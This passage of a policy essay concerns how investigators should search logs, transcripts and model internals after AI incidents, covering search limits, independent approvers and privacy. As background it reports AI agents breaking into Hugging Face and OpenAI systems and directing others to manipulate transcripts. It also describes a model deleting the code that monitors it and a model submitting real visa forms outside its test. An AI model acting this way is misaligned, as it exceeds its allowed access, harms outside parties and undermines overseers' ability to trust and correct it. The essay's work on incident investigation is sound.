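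A ban on using anything learned from an investigation would be excessive. Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 extra training in accepting that a task is impossible, and this reduced biased reasoning on a test kept separate from the training. A developer can similarly repair a faulty test environment, or reward an agent for stopping when it reaches a real system, without penalising what the model wrote. Some training on the chain of thought may also be fairly safe. For instance, rewarding clear writing on every task gives a model less reason to conceal a particular plan than rewarding success and punishing any mention of cheating.

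Published records are harder to keep out of training. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript for other researchers to study, and anyone who collects text from the internet can now include it in a training set. The Hugging Face records would be riskier because more than 15% of the assignments that one coordinating agent gave to others concerned how to manipulate transcripts, and a model trained on the unedited text could learn the methods. Developers can filter known incident records out of their training data, but copies and summaries will get through.

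### Whether searching internals needs a separate reason

An action log records what a model did. By examining the model's internals or running it again, investigators may also discover what it would have done in situations that never arose. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, gives a reason to look beyond the log. In the essay's example, a company catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. The model may have been confused, perhaps deleting the code to make a program faster, or it may have been intentionally evading oversight, and the log would show the same command either way. A simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough for a confused model, but a model evading oversight would get around the filter, so the company would need stronger and more expensive protection.

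Investigators who rerun a model to find out why it deleted a folder may learn that it also lies about the deletion in 5% of reruns, although it never lied to the real user. They should be free to use this finding to decide whether the model is safe to sell, provided that nobody treats it as evidence that the model lied on an earlier occasion. One argument for requiring a separate justification is that an investigation of one incident could turn into a general search for faults. But developers already test models for such tendencies before release, even without an incident, and it would make little sense to restrict investigators more tightly after a model had caused harm.

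The text that investigators feed into the model is a better reason for a separate approval. Recomputing activations from a customer's conversation is a new use of the customer's words, and European investigators would have to consider whether it is compatible with the purpose for which the conversation was originally collected. They could avoid this problem by using a test transcript or an invented conversation when either would answer the question. Access to the weights also needs its own security rules, because a stolen copy of the weights could be far more damaging than a stolen log.

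Naming the question in advance also reduces the risk of being misled by chance. A tool for reading an AI system's internals can look for hundreds of concepts, such as doubt, deception or fear of discovery. If investigators test 200 unrelated concepts and each has a 1% chance of giving a false signal, the chance of at least one false signal is 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). They could then build an explanation around whichever concept appeared. A positive finding is much stronger evidence if they wrote down beforehand the few signals they expected and the result that would count against their theory. They can still explore freely, but they should test anything they find on other transcripts.

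### Four rules tested on the incidents

There are at least four ways to limit a search of stored records, and the incidents provide a rough test of each:

- **A threshold of suspicion.** Investigators may open the records of a particular test only if they already have evidence of misconduct in it.
- **A fixed period.** They may open only records from certain dates. For this test, the period is the four months up to 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in.
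- **A named question.** They may look only for the answer to a written question, such as whether a model broke into a system outside its test.
- **An independent approver.** Someone outside the company must agree to the search.

The table applies the first three. "Allowed" means the rule would have let investigators access the relevant records, whether or not they would have noticed the misconduct.

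| Incident | Threshold of suspicion | Fixed period | Question about break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Anthropic's first three incidents, from April | Missed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Early Opus 4.6, January | Missed | Missed | Allowed |
| Australia's Medicare, June | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed |
| US visa forms, May and August | Unclear | May forms only | Missed |

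Of these limits, a threshold of suspicion works worst. Anthropic began its July search because another company had had an incident. Its staff believed that their own tests had no internet access, and the victims it first managed to reach had noticed nothing. If the rule had required evidence about a particular test, the three incidents would probably still be unknown. A looser threshold would have worked if it let investigators search a whole class of tests once similar tests had gone wrong elsewhere. Such a search intrudes little on privacy when the records come from exercises. For customers' conversations, it would be reasonable to require more evidence before a person reads anything.

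Legal thresholds can also be too high. California officials said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Sidhu and colleagues list the state's four categories of reportable incident: two require death or bodily injury, one requires harm from a catastrophic risk, and one covers deception of the developer that materially increases such a risk. New York has adopted the same definition. If Congress limited the agency that Arnold and Llerena want to incidents that meet this definition, the agency might be unable to investigate the break-in that prompted their proposal.

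OpenAI reported the break-in to the European authorities, but GovAI points out that the European rules do not require an independent outside investigation. The White House has since told developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The threshold for reporting an incident to the authorities can be lower than the threshold for opening private records.

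The fixed period misses the January incident, and OpenAI's actual period, from 26 June to 13 July, would have missed more. It left out the agents' first messages in May and their later control of OpenAI's own systems. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* describes the investigation as covering a single week of a two-month episode. The formal period was longer than that, but the description fits the evidence the investigators received. A time limit still protects people if it stops investigators from reading years of unrelated conversations, but investigators need a way to extend it when the evidence points to an earlier or later date.

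The question about break-ins doesn't cover the visa forms. According to Hoefer, Anthropic had asked a model under test to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. A search of these transcripts for break-ins could therefore have correctly found none. A search for any unauthorised action outside the test would have covered both the visa forms and the break-ins.

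A broader question produces more false alarms, because many harmless web requests could count as actions outside a test. But a narrow one can make a company's clean result look more reassuring than it is.

Requiring an independent approver would not by itself have ruled out any of these searches. It also would not have fixed Anthropic's first search, because the company did not know that the batch containing the January incident had internet access and would have given the approver the same incomplete list. To catch this kind of error, the approver would need to compare the list with another record, such as network logs.

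An independent approver is also hard to find. Anthropic has named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do the job well, but it would have more to lose than a public body from approving a search that embarrassed its client. Aviation's gatekeepers are loyal to the pilots whose names they protect. A group that approves searches of AI logs might likewise need a member who represents users.

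Evidence could also be lost while the company waits for approval, because logs keep expiring. The company can preserve the logs first and ask for permission to read them later. Preservation itself reduces privacy, as the ChatGPT case showed, so the approver should set a date for deleting whatever the search does not need.

A staged search would avoid most of the gaps in the table. Software could scan a whole class of records even when no particular run was under suspicion, as Anthropic's did with 481 million transcripts. An AI model would then read the small share that the scan flagged, and people would read only what the model flagged. The company could do all this on its own with test records, but for customers' records an independent approver would have to agree to the question and the dates, and then agree again before anyone learned a customer's identity. The search would protect privacy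 well only if the early stages kept nothing about unflagged conversations, and it would still miss anything the first scan discarded.

### Findings outside the original question

Searches sometimes turn up things investigators were not looking for. Anthropic found the January batch while collecting transcripts for METR, and researchers reading τ-Bench transcripts to study agents' conduct discovered that the official agent had been given examples from the test. A rule strictly limiting each search to a named question would have required both groups to ignore what they found.

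If investigators find something about an AI system's conduct that they weren't searching for, they should be able to record it, preserve the relevant logs and ask to widen the search. They should keep it separate from the original results, because a search for something else gives a poor estimate of how often such incidents happen.

Investigators should show more restraint with findings about people. Suppose an investigator searching customers' transcripts for break-ins by AI agents reads a message in which a user admits cheating on a tax return. If investigators passed every such message to the authorities, the search for faulty agents would become an investigation of customers, and users would have good reason to avoid services that keep logs. Annex 19 is a useful model because it leaves the decision to release protected safety data to a designated authority. An investigator could likewise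 take the message to the approver, who would normally refuse to release it.

The approver would need to make exceptions for serious crimes, and investigators should be able to act at once on a credible threat to someone's life. Whether the company can use evidence of an employee's conduct should depend on whether that conduct is part of the incident. The company should be able to use a log showing that an engineer knowingly disabled a safeguard, but if the log shows only that the engineer often started work late, the company should have to leave that out of the engineer's file.
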